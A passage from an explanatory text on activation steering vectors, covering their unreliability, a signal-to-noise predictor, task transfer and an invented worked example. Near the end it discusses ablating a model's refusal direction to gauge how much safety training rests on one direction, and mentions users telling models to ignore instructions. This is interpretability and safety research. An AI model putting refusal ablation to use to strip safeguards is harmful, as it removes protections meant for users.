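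In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions, partly because of the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was A and others when it was B, even though the letters were balanced in the training examples. Changing the system or user prompt also weakened the vectors on average. They carried over somewhat better between prompts that made the unsteered model behave in similar ways. Base and chat models often behave very differently, so vectors may carry over poorly between them.

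Later work has partly explained this unreliability. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Vectors were more reliable when the differences within training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the vector. Braun also tried seven kinds of extraction prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and none of the prompts solved the problem.

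Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six instruction-tuned models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the vector)² / (variance of the positive examples + variance of the negative examples)

Each variance is the total over all dimensions of the activations. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vectors steered. It also takes very little compute, because it needs only the activations used to build the vector. A very low ratio for a base model's refusal vector would be a warning that the extraction had failed, before anyone moved the vector to another model.

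The ratio of separation to variance can't replace a steering test. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions, so the ratio still needs testing on free text. Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and success in open-ended answers (a correlation of −0.05), but they did not divide the separation by the variance, so their result does not directly contradict Bhattarai and Alhanai's.

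Subbiah and colleagues tested whether vectors keep their effect when the task changes. They used answers to short general questions to build 36 vectors for writing styles, then applied them while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarised documents or wrote emails. The effect often weakened, more so in summaries than in emails. Vectors for writing in the second person and for using headings carried over poorly in both models, while the vector for writing like a tweet became more effective. Different judges scored the two settings on different scales, so some of these changes may come from the scoring. Even so, a vector tuned on short questions needs another test on the task it will be used for.

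### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone moves a vector from a base model to its chat model and measures the share of free answers that show the target behaviour:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.10 |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.12 |
| Transferred vector | 0.55 |
| Native vector | 0.90 |
| Prompt | 0.95 |
| Prompt and transferred vector | 0.96 |

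The normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.56. The random vector's gain is only about 0.03, so most of the transferred vector's effect must come from its direction. The chat model evidently responds to the base model's direction, but less strongly than to its own. The two models therefore seem to share part of the representation, and ablation would show whether the chat model also relies on that part without steering.

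Adding the vector to the prompt gives almost no extra control over the chat model. The prompt alone scores 0.95 on 200 test requests, and adding the vector raises the score by 0.01, or two answers. It would take thousands of requests to tell such a small improvement from chance, and any loss of fluency or accuracy would probably outweigh the gain. Because the prompt alone already scores close to the maximum, this test can't show whether the vector would help a weaker prompt.

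The score of 0.55 could mean that the vector works every time on about half of the requests and never on the rest, or that it works about half the time on every request. Running each request several times would distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the vector's effect may depend on the topic or wording of the request. In the second, increasing the vector's strength might be enough to make it work consistently.

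### When losing to a prompt does not settle the matter

A prompt can't replace a vector for learning what a direction represents, because a prompt changes many things in the activations at once and we can't tell from its success which direction produced the behaviour. In the invented example, this means comparing 0.55 with 0.12 and ignoring the prompt's score.

A user can prompt a model not to refuse, but a prompt can't remove one direction and leave everything else in place, as ablation does. This makes ablation useful for finding out how much of a model's safety training depends on a single direction. Panickssery and colleagues suggest a related test for hidden weaknesses. If a small push to the activations easily triggers a harmful behaviour, that behaviour may also appear in ordinary use, even if testers haven't found a prompt that causes it.

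In practice, steering vectors can also hold up better than system prompts when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions, and their strength can be adjusted continuously. Ostermann and colleagues also note that steering is easy to switch off. This is a good reason to prefer it to fine-tuning, which is hard to undo, but not to prompting, since prompts are also easy to remove.
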